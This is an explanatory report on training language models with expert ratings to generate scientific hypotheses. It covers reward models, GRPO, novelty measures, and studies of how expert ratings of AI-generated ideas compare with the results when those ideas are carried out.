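# Training language models on expert ratings to produce new scientific insights

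## The proposal and how training on ratings works

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. One proposal for getting such a model to produce new scientific ideas is to train it on expert ratings. The model writes many short ideas, scientists mark the ones that are original or draw a useful connection, and developers use those marks to train the model further, so that its next batch contains more of what the scientists liked. AI companies already use much the same method to make chatbots helpful and polite. In the proposal, scientists replace the ordinary raters and judge originality instead of helpfulness.

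The proposal has no single author. People have reached it in different ways, usually starting from the observation that models can now generate thousands of ideas very cheaply, but most are bad and someone has to find the few good ones. If experts' ratings reflect the skill of finding them, a model might learn that skill from the ratings. Whether the ideas it then produces are more likely to be true is a separate, harder question.

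### One idea through the loop

Suppose a researcher gives a model this request: propose a way to tell a relapse of vivax malaria from a new infection. (The vivax parasite can lie dormant in the liver for months, so a second bout of fever may or may not involve a second mosquito.) One of the replies, an invention for the sake of illustration, reads:

> Seismologists use statistics to separate aftershocks from unrelated earthquakes. The same statistics, applied to the dates when patients fall ill, might separate relapses from new infections.

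A snippet is a short generated text that an expert can rate on its own. The policy is the model that writes the snippets and that the loop trains.

The policy starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This teaches it enough to connect subjects as distant as earthquakes and malaria, but does little to make it favor good ideas over dull ones, because the text contains plenty of both. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that a model trained only to predict its data comes out average because it imitates good and bad alike. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more select set of examples, helps only so far. A policy fine-tuned on excellent papers will sound more like an excellent paper, but it still has had no feedback on which of its own ideas were good.

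That is what the experts are for. Suppose the policy writes four snippets for the malaria request. Besides the aftershock idea, it proposes comparing the parasites' DNA across the two episodes, asking patients about recent travel, and training a neural network on hospital records. The expert marks the aftershock idea and leaves the rest blank. Each combination of a marked and an unmarked snippet makes a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same request with a label for the one the judge preferred. One mark among four snippets gives three pairs, two marks give four, and marking everything or nothing gives none. Experts can also compare snippets two at a time. Gwern gives the usual reason, which is that people find it hard to place things on a scale from 1 to 10, but a statistician can reconstruct the underlying scale from enough better-or-worse choices.

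Nobody is going to rate every snippet that the rest of the training needs. Gwern's round numbers are thousands of human choices against millions of snippets to score. So a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the choices. It reads a snippet and returns a number, and the standard way to tie those numbers to the experts' choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

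Equal scores give each idea a 50% chance of being preferred. If the aftershock idea scores 1.6 and the DNA idea 0.8, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted chance that an expert prefers the aftershock idea is about 69%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the experts' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. Here it is about 0.37 if the expert preferred the aftershock idea and 1.17 if the expert preferred the DNA idea.

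The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the result, so a score of 1.6 has no meaning by itself and doesn't mean that an idea is probably true. The formula also gives the same 69% preference for the aftershock idea whether every expert leans slightly towards it or 69 in 100 love it and the other 31 think it is nonsense. The second case seems more interesting for scientific ideas, but a single score doesn't show which case applies.

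Next, the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The usual objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The first term is the average score of the snippets the policy writes. The second is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. The divergence is the average, over snippets the policy now writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each snippet is than it was under the starting model. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

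The best policy under this objective gives each snippet its probability under the starting model times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β lets the scores change the probabilities more. Suppose the starting model wrote the DNA idea fifty times as often as the aftershock idea, which scores 0.8 higher. With β at 0.5, the gap multiplies the aftershock idea's odds against the DNA idea by e^1.6, or about 5, so the DNA idea is still ten times as likely. With β at 0.1, the factor is e^8, or about 3,000, and the aftershock idea becomes sixty times as likely as the DNA idea.

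This kind of training therefore mostly reweights ideas the starting model could already write. An idea that model had almost no chance of writing would need an enormous score to become likely, and it can't be scored until the policy happens to produce it. Making rare good ideas common would still be very valuable. The aftershock snippet, for example, was something the starting model could already produce, though rarely.

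A popular algorithm for the actual updates is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples several outputs for one request, scores them, subtracts the group's average and (in the standard version) divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is each output's advantage. Outputs with a positive advantage become likelier and the others less likely. For the four malaria ideas the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.81:

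| Snippet | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershock statistics | 1.6 | +1.1 | +1.36 |
| Compare parasite DNA | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.37 |
| Ask about travel | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.37 |
| Neural network on records | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.36 |

Subtracting 3 points from every reward leaves the last column unchanged, so training encourages the best of four terrible ideas as strongly as the best of four brilliant ones. Dividing every reward by 100 also leaves the column unchanged, so when four ideas are nearly equal, noise in the reward model determines which of them training encourages.

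Researchers have built idea generators this way. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) used groups of four ideas, normalized rewards within each group, and capped each idea at 256 tokens during training, or roughly 190 words. *TIGER* (2026) used GRPO with a reward model for one researcher's taste. It also had a separate model rewrite each idea in neutral prose before scoring, so that persuasive wording would not raise the score, and it reduced the reward for ideas that repackaged existing work or would matter little even if they succeeded.

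The loop then repeats. Because the policy has changed, its new snippets differ from the ones the reward model was trained on, and the policy can now exploit the reward model's errors. Expert ratings of the new snippets correct those errors. Without these corrections, the score can keep rising while the ideas get worse, which is called over-optimization.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Most of these methods predate modern chatbots. Christiano and colleagues introduced learning from human preferences for deep networks in 2017, using people's choices between short clips of simple video games. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. In the same period, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, imagined a network that "reverse-engineered the expressed artistic preferences of hundreds of human experts". He added that how well it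 would work was an empirical question.

Gwern tried this kind of training with one rater instead of hundreds. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Gwern went through 23 rounds of training and sampling on music and poetry and collected about 7,400 ratings. In a blind comparison at the end, samples from the tuned model won 93 times out of 210, or 44%, which is compatible with no difference. Gwern mainly suspected that there were too few ratings, since some of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks had needed up to 60,000, and the reward model seemed both inaccurate and easy to fool. A bug in the released code had also made training on tunes impossible at first. The code gave a fixed score of −1 to any text without a full stop near the beginning. Tunes in the text notation Gwern used mostly contain no full stops, so every tune got −1 until Gwern found and removed the rule.

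A later and much more casual test looked at ideas, which the earlier work had not. The tester gave GPT-3-era models three patterns of argument and asked for new examples of each. The best known of the patterns says that if you never miss a plane, you spend too much time at airports. The models produced lines about overcooked meals, parking tickets and flat tires. One reader judged about half of the first twenty to be mostly false and found two that were both mostly true and mostly new, the one about parking tickets and one about catching colds. Another reader found a different line, about quarrels with family members, to be new and perhaps useful. A handful of blog comments is very weak evidence, but this kind of disagreement is typical when people rate originality.

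In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, then put ten questions to both Dennett and the model. Experts on Dennett's work, shown his answer alongside four from the model, picked the real one about half the time. Chance was one in five, and the researchers had expected at least 80%. They suggest that experts might generate many outputs from such a model and pick the most interesting as a source of ideas. This is the selection half of the loop, without the step of training the model on what the experts pick.

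Gwern's later essay *LLM Daydreaming* proposes a full feedback loop without experts. A program draws two random concepts from a store, a generator model looks for a non-obvious link between them, and a critic model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Ideas that pass go back into the store to be combined again. The scheme relies on the generator–verifier gap, meaning that recognizing a good idea is easier than having one. Gwern expects nearly all the combinations to be worthless and estimates the extra cost at up to twenty times that of ordinary use.

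The essay also suggests labeling the results as interesting or uninteresting, training on them, and then prompting the model for "interesting" ones, although Gwern had doubted in the GPT-2 write-up that prompting for five-star text would work because he thought goodness was too subtle a property. Gwern also worries that such a search is "dangerously self-adversarial" and may need outside review before anything enters the store. Expert ratings could be one form of that review.

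### The dispute of 2025

Gwern wrote the essay to explain why language models seemed to have made no breakthrough despite having tens of millions of serious users. Others were debating the same question. In *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, Cole Wyeth (2025), a theoretical computer scientist, wrote of the models, "They have never done anything important." They had absorbed more information than any human could, yet had made no novel connection in any science. Wyeth took this to mean that they lacked some function of intelligence altogether, and that reaching human level would take more insights, probably decades' worth.

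Wyeth's argument rested partly on the claim that next-word prediction leaves a model almost no room to deliberate. A commenter showed that this was too strong, because a model's internal work on earlier words remains available when it processes later ones. Wyeth conceded this and made a narrower claim, that nothing in the training rewards thinking that is useful for the question at hand. Wyeth also accepted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which includes the expert-rating loop, "changes the story", but said it would not fully solve the problem.

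The reply most relevant to the proposal came from a commenter, AnthonyC, who argued that nobody, except perhaps in coding, had given a model the kind of training that turns a talented person into a researcher. Testing whether such training works would take hundreds of thousands of dollars and subjective years of guidance and feedback. Showing that it doesn't work would take hundreds of such attempts across fields and teaching methods, because most humans fail at original research too. This is a good reason not to conclude from the record of early 2025 that models can't do original research, but it is not evidence that feedback would succeed.

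Abram Demski had heard a second-hand story that would be a counterexample to the "never". In the story, a chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis asked a language model for help. The model gave a plausible explanation of what was going wrong and suggested a modified setup, which worked. The chemist assumed the model had picked the idea up online, but searched for it and found nothing. Demski opened a thread to ask whether anyone could confirm the story or supply others. The answers were unconvincing, and the reasons why are the most useful thing about them.

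The immunologist Derya Unutmaz had reported that OpenAI's model o1-pro came up with a strikingly creative idea for cancer immunotherapy. A skeptic asked whether the idea had worked or had solved an existing problem. Google's "co-scientist" system had produced five hypotheses about a question in microbiology, and one matched a team's unpublished result. One participant replied that with enough hypotheses and a known answer, something on the list is bound to sound right. Others suspected that the system had received strong hints. DeepMind's FunSearch had found a record-size solution to the cap set problem in combinatorics, but it had generated millions of programs to do so, and to the skeptics it looked more like a search engine with a language model inside. In a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, the models had contributed a conjecture and an elegant proof, which the human authors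 had picked out from many wrong ones.

Unutmaz's report, in which a specialist reads a model's idea and rates it highly, is close to what the proposal would collect. The skeptics in Demski's thread gave such a rating almost no weight until somebody had tested the idea. One participant was kinder to the mathematics paper, arguing that when a model proposes ideas and a person filters them, the two share the insight, and that people who credit only the human would be shocked when models learned to filter for themselves. The proposal is, more or less, to teach models to filter.

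Wyeth had said in the thread that proving any open mathematical conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed it for the purpose. AI systems have since met that standard, resolving Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, among others, in 2026. The question now is whether training on expert ratings can lead to more such insights.

### New to whom

In this report, an insight is an idea that is new, correct and useful for understanding or solving something. A discovery is an insight that proof, experiment or other testing has confirmed. The aftershock snippet shows why "new" is the hardest of these terms to define.

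An insight might be new in the strict sense that nobody has published it, which is tedious to establish. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) points out that the volume of published work makes checking by hand impractical, that judgments of novelty depend on what the judge knows, and that experts can say whether two ideas are similar more easily than they can say why one is more novel.

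The snippet might also be new only to the rater. A malaria specialist who has never read a seismology journal may honestly rate it as surprising, while a statistician remembers a paper on it. Unless someone searches the literature, the reward model learns what surprises malaria specialists. The problem is worst for ideas that connect distant fields, which the proposal is meant to produce, because few raters know both fields.

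Finally, it might be new to the model, meaning absent from the training text or improbable given the request. A computer can measure this without human raters. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* takes the fraction of word sequences in an output that never occurred in training and combines it with a quality score by a harmonic mean, so a text weak on either count scores low. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) derives a score for value and originality from mutual information, a measure of how much a model's input and output reveal about each other, and uses it as a GRPO reward. But wording is an unreliable guide to whether an idea is new, because a text can restate an old idea in unseen wording or express an unpublished one in familiar phrases. The two kinds of newness can also conflict in the ratings, since the first paper warns that non-expert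 judges may favor text the model has memorized. The KL penalty also discourages newness to the model by lowering the policy's reward when it regularly produces text that was improbable under the starting model.

Even if experts rated the ideas as more original, several conclusions one might want to draw from that could be false. The evidence has to support each of three claims separately.

The proposal makes two claims. The first is that a model can learn expert judgment. Researchers can test this by holding back some preference pairs from training and measuring how often the reward model predicts the expert's choice, where guessing would score 50%. The second is that training a policy on that learned judgment yields ideas experts prefer. Testing this requires new ratings from experts who don't know which model wrote each idea. Gwern ran a test of this kind on tunes, and the result, 93 out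 of 210, was negative.

Ratings cannot establish the third claim, that the preferred ideas are more often new and true, no matter how many are collected. Someone would have to check the ideas, and the loop does not require that. For the aftershock snippet, they would have to search two literatures to see whether the idea is new. To see whether it is true, they would then run the statistics on patients whose relapses and reinfections are already known from other evidence, and count how many the method gets right.

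## What scientists reward when they rate a hypothesis, and how well novelty can be measured

The largest set of ratings of the kind the proposal needs comes from a survey of scientists. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write hypotheses about questions from scientists' own recent papers, then asked those scientists to rate the hypotheses. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, but nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true.

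### How the survey worked

The researchers began with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), about two thirds of them in biology and most of the rest in medicine, with some social science and chemistry. For each paper, a language model extracted the authors' own hypotheses and wrote a short summary of the background, ending with the puzzle they set out to solve. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the summary alone. The researchers sent each author five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible.

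The main danger was leakage, in which a model could repeat a paper's answer because the summary hinted at it or because the model had seen the paper in pretraining. To catch hints, the researchers had a model reword each of 1,000 hypotheses from the papers 20 times, then measured how similar the rewordings were to the originals. Since 95% of the rewordings had a similarity of at least 0.82, the researchers discarded any summary with a sentence that close to the paper's hypothesis. Two people who read 300 of the summaries judged that 92% and 82% of them, respectively, gave no clue to the direction of the paper's answer. To limit memorization, the researchers excluded arXiv from the survey, because papers on that preprint server are a standard part of training data. A search through a sample of one public training corpus found four apparent matches, none of them real. This is reassuring about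 open models, but less so about commercial models whose training data is secret.

Scientists had to pass a short test on the definitions before they could rate anything. They then used four scales:

| Rating | Scale | Meaning of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1–9 | Stands out from the given background and follows an unconventional line of reasoning |
| Feasibility | 1–9 | Has measurable variables and an experiment that is easy to picture |
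| Probability | 1–9 | Very likely to be true, even without a test |
| Willingness to pursue | 1–7 | The scientist would very much like to study it for a new paper |

The rating instructions defined novelty relative to the summary on the screen, so a hypothesis from a ten-year-old paper could score 9 if the summary left it out and the rater didn't know the paper. The instructions also asked whether the idea was "interesting", so the novelty score partly reflects importance. They said a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive", which tends to lower the probability scores of surprising ideas almost by definition.

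### What made a hypothesis worth pursuing

To remove the difference between generous and harsh raters, Bao and colleagues compared each rating with the same scientist's average. Among hypotheses that were otherwise alike, one extra point of probability went with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists did reward novelty, but it took about two and a half extra points of it to make up for one point less of probability. The association between probability and willingness was a little stronger in biology and medicine (about 0.33) than in social science (0.27). Together, the factors in the analysis explained about 40% of the variation in willingness, so reasons that weren't measured may explain much of the rest.

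Suppose an expert who wrote a paper on vivax malaria rates the aftershock idea 8 for novelty and 4 for probability, and the DNA idea 3 for novelty and 8 for probability, with equal feasibility. Relative to the DNA idea, the aftershock idea gains 5 × 0.12 = 0.60 points of willingness from its higher novelty and loses 4 × 0.31 = 1.24 from its lower probability. On average, such an expert's willingness would therefore be 0.64 points higher for the DNA idea. The same expert would choose the aftershock idea as more novel, so the two snippets form opposite preference pairs depending on whether the question is about willingness or novelty.

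Scientists also tended to prefer ideas that resembled their own. The researchers measured resemblance with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A rise of 0.1 in similarity to the scientist's own hypotheses went with ratings about 0.3 points higher for probability, 0.2 higher for feasibility and 0.3 lower for novelty. Willingness also rose by 0.13 points beyond what those three ratings accounted for. When these effects are added together, the closer idea is about 0.23 points more attractive, despite its lower novelty.

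The raters' preference for ideas close to their own probably comes partly from knowledge. They had already written their papers, so many of them knew whether their own hypothesis had worked out, and an idea close to one that had worked is more likely to be true. The survey can't separate this effect from fondness for their own ideas.

Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the ideas. The most cited people in a field rated their willingness 0.16 points lower than the least cited did, although the two groups gave similar scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. This need not distort the training data if each preference pair compares two ratings by the same scientist, because someone who is equally reluctant about all five hypotheses still ranks them in the same order.

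A reward model trained on "would pursue" ratings would mostly learn which ideas look safe and are close to the raters' existing work. It would also learn facts about the raters that are unrelated to the idea, such as what their laboratories can afford. A policy trained on its scores would probably write sensible next steps, which many scientists would be glad to have, but the aftershock idea would tend to score lower.

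Training on "novel" has the opposite fault. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on the novelty ratings alone, then used it to predict which of two hypotheses the scientist had rated more feasible. It was right 41–49% of the time, and 44–53% for probability, so it does not screen out ideas that are novel because they are implausible. Developers could combine several ratings, but they would have to decide how much probability to give up for a point of novelty. The survey's rate of two and a half to one describes the trade-off scientists make, and there is no particular reason to think that rate produces the most discoveries.

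Models can hardly learn from the ratings to propose null hypotheses, which claim that an effect other people would expect is absent, because they almost never write them. Human authors proposed one in about 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. If none of the five snippets is a null hypothesis, no preference pair can favor one, even if the scientist would have liked it.

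The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and the consent page warned that some might be weak on purpose. Everyone read the same notice, so comparisons among the hypotheses are fairly safe, but the same idea might have scored differently if it had come from a colleague. The scientists rated ideas about their own topic, so they knew the puzzle well but may have known little about a distant field that a hypothesis linked to it. Fewer than 5% of the roughly 112,000 people invited gave usable ratings, although those who did resembled the others in field, age, output and citations. Finally, scientists who say in a 15-minute survey that they would pursue an idea aren't committing to do so.

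### Measuring novelty without experts

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers would like a program to measure novelty instead. There are several ways to do it:

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram novelty | Counts the two- or three-word sequences that the idea and the background share, divides by all the distinct sequences in both, and subtracts the result from 1 | Old ideas in fresh wording score high |
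| Embedding distance | Subtracts the similarity of the two texts' embeddings from 1 | An irrelevant idea is also far from the background |
| Perplexity | Measures how improbable the idea's words are under a language model that has just processed the background | Jargon and clumsy phrasing raise the score |
| Literature-based checker | Searches for related papers, then has a language model compare the idea with them | Any paper that the search doesn't find |
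| AI judge | Prompts a language model to score ideas or to choose between them | Work the model doesn't know, and its own leanings |

N-gram novelty is the easiest measure to game. Suppose the background already mentions the plan to "compare the parasites' DNA across the two episodes", and a model proposes to "sequence the pathogen from both illnesses and see whether the genomes match". The proposal restates the plan, but the two phrases share no pair of neighboring words, so the proposal gets the maximum score of 1 when compared with that phrase.

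Perplexity seems to measure something consistently, but not what scientists rate as novelty. Bao and colleagues computed it with four language models, and the results agreed closely, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. But the average of the four had little or no correlation with the scientists' novelty ratings.

Of these methods, only a literature-based checker looks directly for earlier publication, and its weak point is the search. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* explains that many such checkers search by keyword and so miss papers that use other words for the same thing. AI Scientist, an automated research system, searched in rounds and labeled an idea novel by default if it reached no decision within the allowed rounds. Outside evaluators found that it had labeled micro-batching, a well-established technique for training neural networks, as novel.

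The same paper shows how hard it is for people to agree on novelty. Two of its authors sorted 51 ideas into novel, moderately novel and not novel, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then dropped the middle category and judged ideas only against the papers supplied. An idea counted as novel if it differed from all of those papers in its purpose, mechanism or method of evaluation, or if it combined or applied them in a new way. Kappa rose to 0.68. In four of the eight remaining disagreements, one of them had overlooked a detail in a paper. They reached this decent agreement by judging whether an idea differed from a few papers rather than whether it was new, so an old idea with a new method of evaluation would count as novel.

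Bao and colleagues compared the automatic measures with the scientists' ratings on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses from the survey that they had kept out of training. A measure got a pair right if it gave the higher score to the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher. On novelty, nearly every measure performed close to chance. Three leading reward models built to predict which chatbot replies people prefer got 47–51% of pairs right.

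AI judges that scored each hypothesis separately were right about which of two was more novel only 30–43% of the time. Ties seem to be the main reason this is below the 50% expected from guessing. The judges gave almost every hypothesis a score somewhat above the middle of the scale, and equal scores left them without a winner. Telling them to use extreme scores barely helped. When they had to choose between the two hypotheses, they were right 53–61% of the time, although their choices shifted when the researchers swapped the order or asked which hypothesis was worse instead.

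These results mean that a developer can't replace the scientists with one of these programs and expect roughly the same training signal. The programs may still be useful for finding ideas new to the literature. The scientists judged newness relative to a summary, so a program may find an older paper containing an idea that a scientist rated as new.

AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than human ones. Bao and colleagues had two AI judges rate the authors' own hypotheses alongside the models' for 5,000 puzzles. On the 9-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the human ones 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Feasibility and probability scores hardly differed between the two groups.

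Bao and colleagues treat the gap as a bias. It may be one, but the survey can't settle this because the scientists never rated the novelty of their own hypotheses on the same scale. Human experts in a blind comparison, described in the next section, also found AI ideas more novel. The survey's design could also explain the gap, because the summaries came from introductions that the scientists had written to lead up to their own hypotheses. Those hypotheses may look expected to anyone who has just read the summary.

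*LiveIdeaBench* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave more than 40 models single scientific keywords and used judges drawn from ten leading models to score the originality of the resulting ideas. Any biases the judges share will affect the ranking. If developers used the scores as a reward, the model being trained would learn those biases too.

### How well a model can predict the ratings

Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings, starting from Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. They used the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra term for the size of the gap between two ratings. Each scientist's five hypotheses make ten pairs, but the researchers kept only the four adjacent pairs in each list. When they included pairs that followed logically from the others, the model reached nearly 90% accuracy on its training data but less than 60% on new data.

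The version trained only on biologists predicted their choices in new pairs 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The version for social scientists reached 64%, 62% and 67%. A single model for all fields did worse in biology, at 63% for novelty, which suggests that fields differ somewhat in taste and that the model can learn some of the difference. These results are good evidence that a model can partly learn expert judgment, although even 69% is only a modest gain over guessing.

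However, the reward model's input included the scientist's own hypotheses. Since scientists gave lower novelty scores to ideas that resembled their own, the model could get some of its accuracy by checking how much each idea differed from those hypotheses. This is a fair way to predict one person's ratings, but it is less useful for training a policy on a new question, for which no expert may have written a hypothesis yet.

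The researchers compare their result with the agreement between independent peer reviewers. For pairs of papers drawn from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, two sets of reviewers ranked the papers the same way 61% of the time. The reward model did better, but on a different task. It predicted two ratings by one person, whose standards presumably stayed much the same from one hypothesis to the next, whereas each peer-review comparison involved four people scoring whole papers, mostly in computing. A better test would ask other scientists to predict the same ratings.

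Agreement of 61% sounds dismal, but individual reviewers can be more accurate than that. Suppose one paper in each pair really is better, and every reviewer picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.61

This gives p ≈ 0.73, so each reviewer orders about 73% of pairs correctly. A majority of three is right when all three or exactly two of them are right:

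p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.83

Five reviewers together would pick the better paper about 88% of the time. On these assumptions, it is well worth paying for several ratings of each snippet. The same assumptions also limit how accurate a reward model can appear when it is tested against a single reviewer. A model that always picked the better paper would match that reviewer's choice only 73% of the time, because the reviewer is wrong in the other cases.

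This result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. The same equation has a second solution, p ≈ 0.27, because two reviewers who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. Pairs may also differ in difficulty. If 22% of pairs had an obvious winner and reviewers tossed coins over the rest, they would still agree 61% of the time, but each would be right in only 61% of cases, and so would a majority vote, however many reviewers took part. We can't distinguish these situations from the agreement rate alone. And if reviewers share a prejudice, adding more of them makes the verdict more consistent but no more accurate.

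### Disagreement and novelty in peer review

Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, show how such disagreement affects decisions. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits that experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat at the 2021 conference, by which time submissions had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. In both years, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

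Some of the disagreement was mild. The 23% falls to 16% if papers that a committee had marked as borderline count as agreement. But the committees agreed much less about the best papers, which is where the proposal needs experts most. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. By Beygelzimer and colleagues' measure, this was 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptance. These choices also took broad appeal into account, which may be especially subjective. Still, if snippets are anything like papers, ratings will be more reliable for rejecting the weaker majority than for finding the one brilliant idea in a hundred.

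In a survey at the same conference, even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about which paper was better roughly a third of the time.

Averaging over more experts would reduce this kind of noise, but not a shared dislike of unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for this dislike in a real competition for medical research grants. They recruited 142 researchers at a medical school and randomly gave each 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's names.

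They calculated novelty automatically from standard subject keywords that a librarian had assigned to each proposal. The score was the share of possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. For example, a proposal tagged with both earthquakes and vivax malaria would gain novelty if no earlier paper had both tags. The measure has the usual weakness that two subjects may never have been combined because there is nothing to gain from it.

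In an analysis of 689 of the evaluations, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower on a 10-point scale than the least novel ones, after controlling for topic, length and the applicant's publication record. In a more flexible analysis, most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, a little extra novelty raised the score.

The evaluators' own expertise also affected their scores. Those whose publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it roughly a point lower than those who worked furthest away, and because evaluators were assigned at random, the distance itself caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more flaws. This is compatible with the survey, in which scientists preferred ideas close to their own, because knowing a subject well is different from having already proposed nearly the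 same answer. When the researchers ranked the proposals by the scores of their closest experts instead of by everyone's, the average proposal moved 32 places out of 150. In the malaria example, ratings from malaria specialists and ratings from seismologists might well produce different reward models.

Boudreau and colleagues think that experts misjudge very novel work because they interpret it through what they already know. They couldn't assign novelty at random, however, and they admit that very novel proposals might do worse on average. A reward model should copy the experts' low marks if they are accurate, but if they come from misunderstanding, copying them will steer the policy away from the ideas that the loop is supposed to find, and the better the model predicts the experts, the more reliably this will happen. Finding out which is true would require carrying out the ideas that experts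 marked down as well as the ones they liked.

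## Whether highly rated ideas hold up when they are checked or carried out

Researchers at Stanford had other people carry out ideas that experts liked and ideas that experts didn't, though only in one area of computer science. They began with a blind comparison of ideas from people and from a language model.

### The blind comparison

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. They paid each researcher $300 to write one idea within ten days. Each idea had to be a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as safety or factual accuracy.

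For each human idea, an AI system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, produced one on the same topic. The system looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ran a tournament in which the model chose the better of two proposals. One of the researchers also picked a separate set from the same pool by hand.

Writing style can reveal whether a person or an AI wrote a proposal, so all the proposals followed the same template and a language model then rewrote them in a uniform style. One of the researchers checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell AI ideas from human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. However, the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words, compared with 902 for the human ones, and the extra length may have helped them.

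Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each. These are the average scores, from 1 to 10:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas were rated more novel than the human ideas in every analysis, while the difference in feasibility was small enough to be due to chance. But the human ideas weren't the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the writers ranked the idea they submitted in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

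The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to distinguish the other group's top quarter of ideas from its bottom quarter. This worked 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same measure gave 66% and 72% for papers at two machine-learning conferences, probably because finished papers contain results to judge. With 298 reviews, the averages can still show that AI ideas look more novel as a group, but the proposed loop trains on the scores of single ideas, which are much less reliable.

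### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each turn one idea into a finished project. Each researcher got a random idea within their chosen topics, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours each, and each produced working code and a short paper. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the results, also without knowing where the ideas had come from.

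| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, by margins that chance is unlikely to explain. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that lead could easily be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but it does not establish which group was better.

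Sloppy work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to be the reason. Reviewers rated both groups of projects about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, and the researchers made about three changes per idea in each group. Six AI ideas had called for people to judge a model's outputs, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Reviewers had been excited about one of these ideas because it involved consulting native speakers. Leaving out all six didn't change the result.

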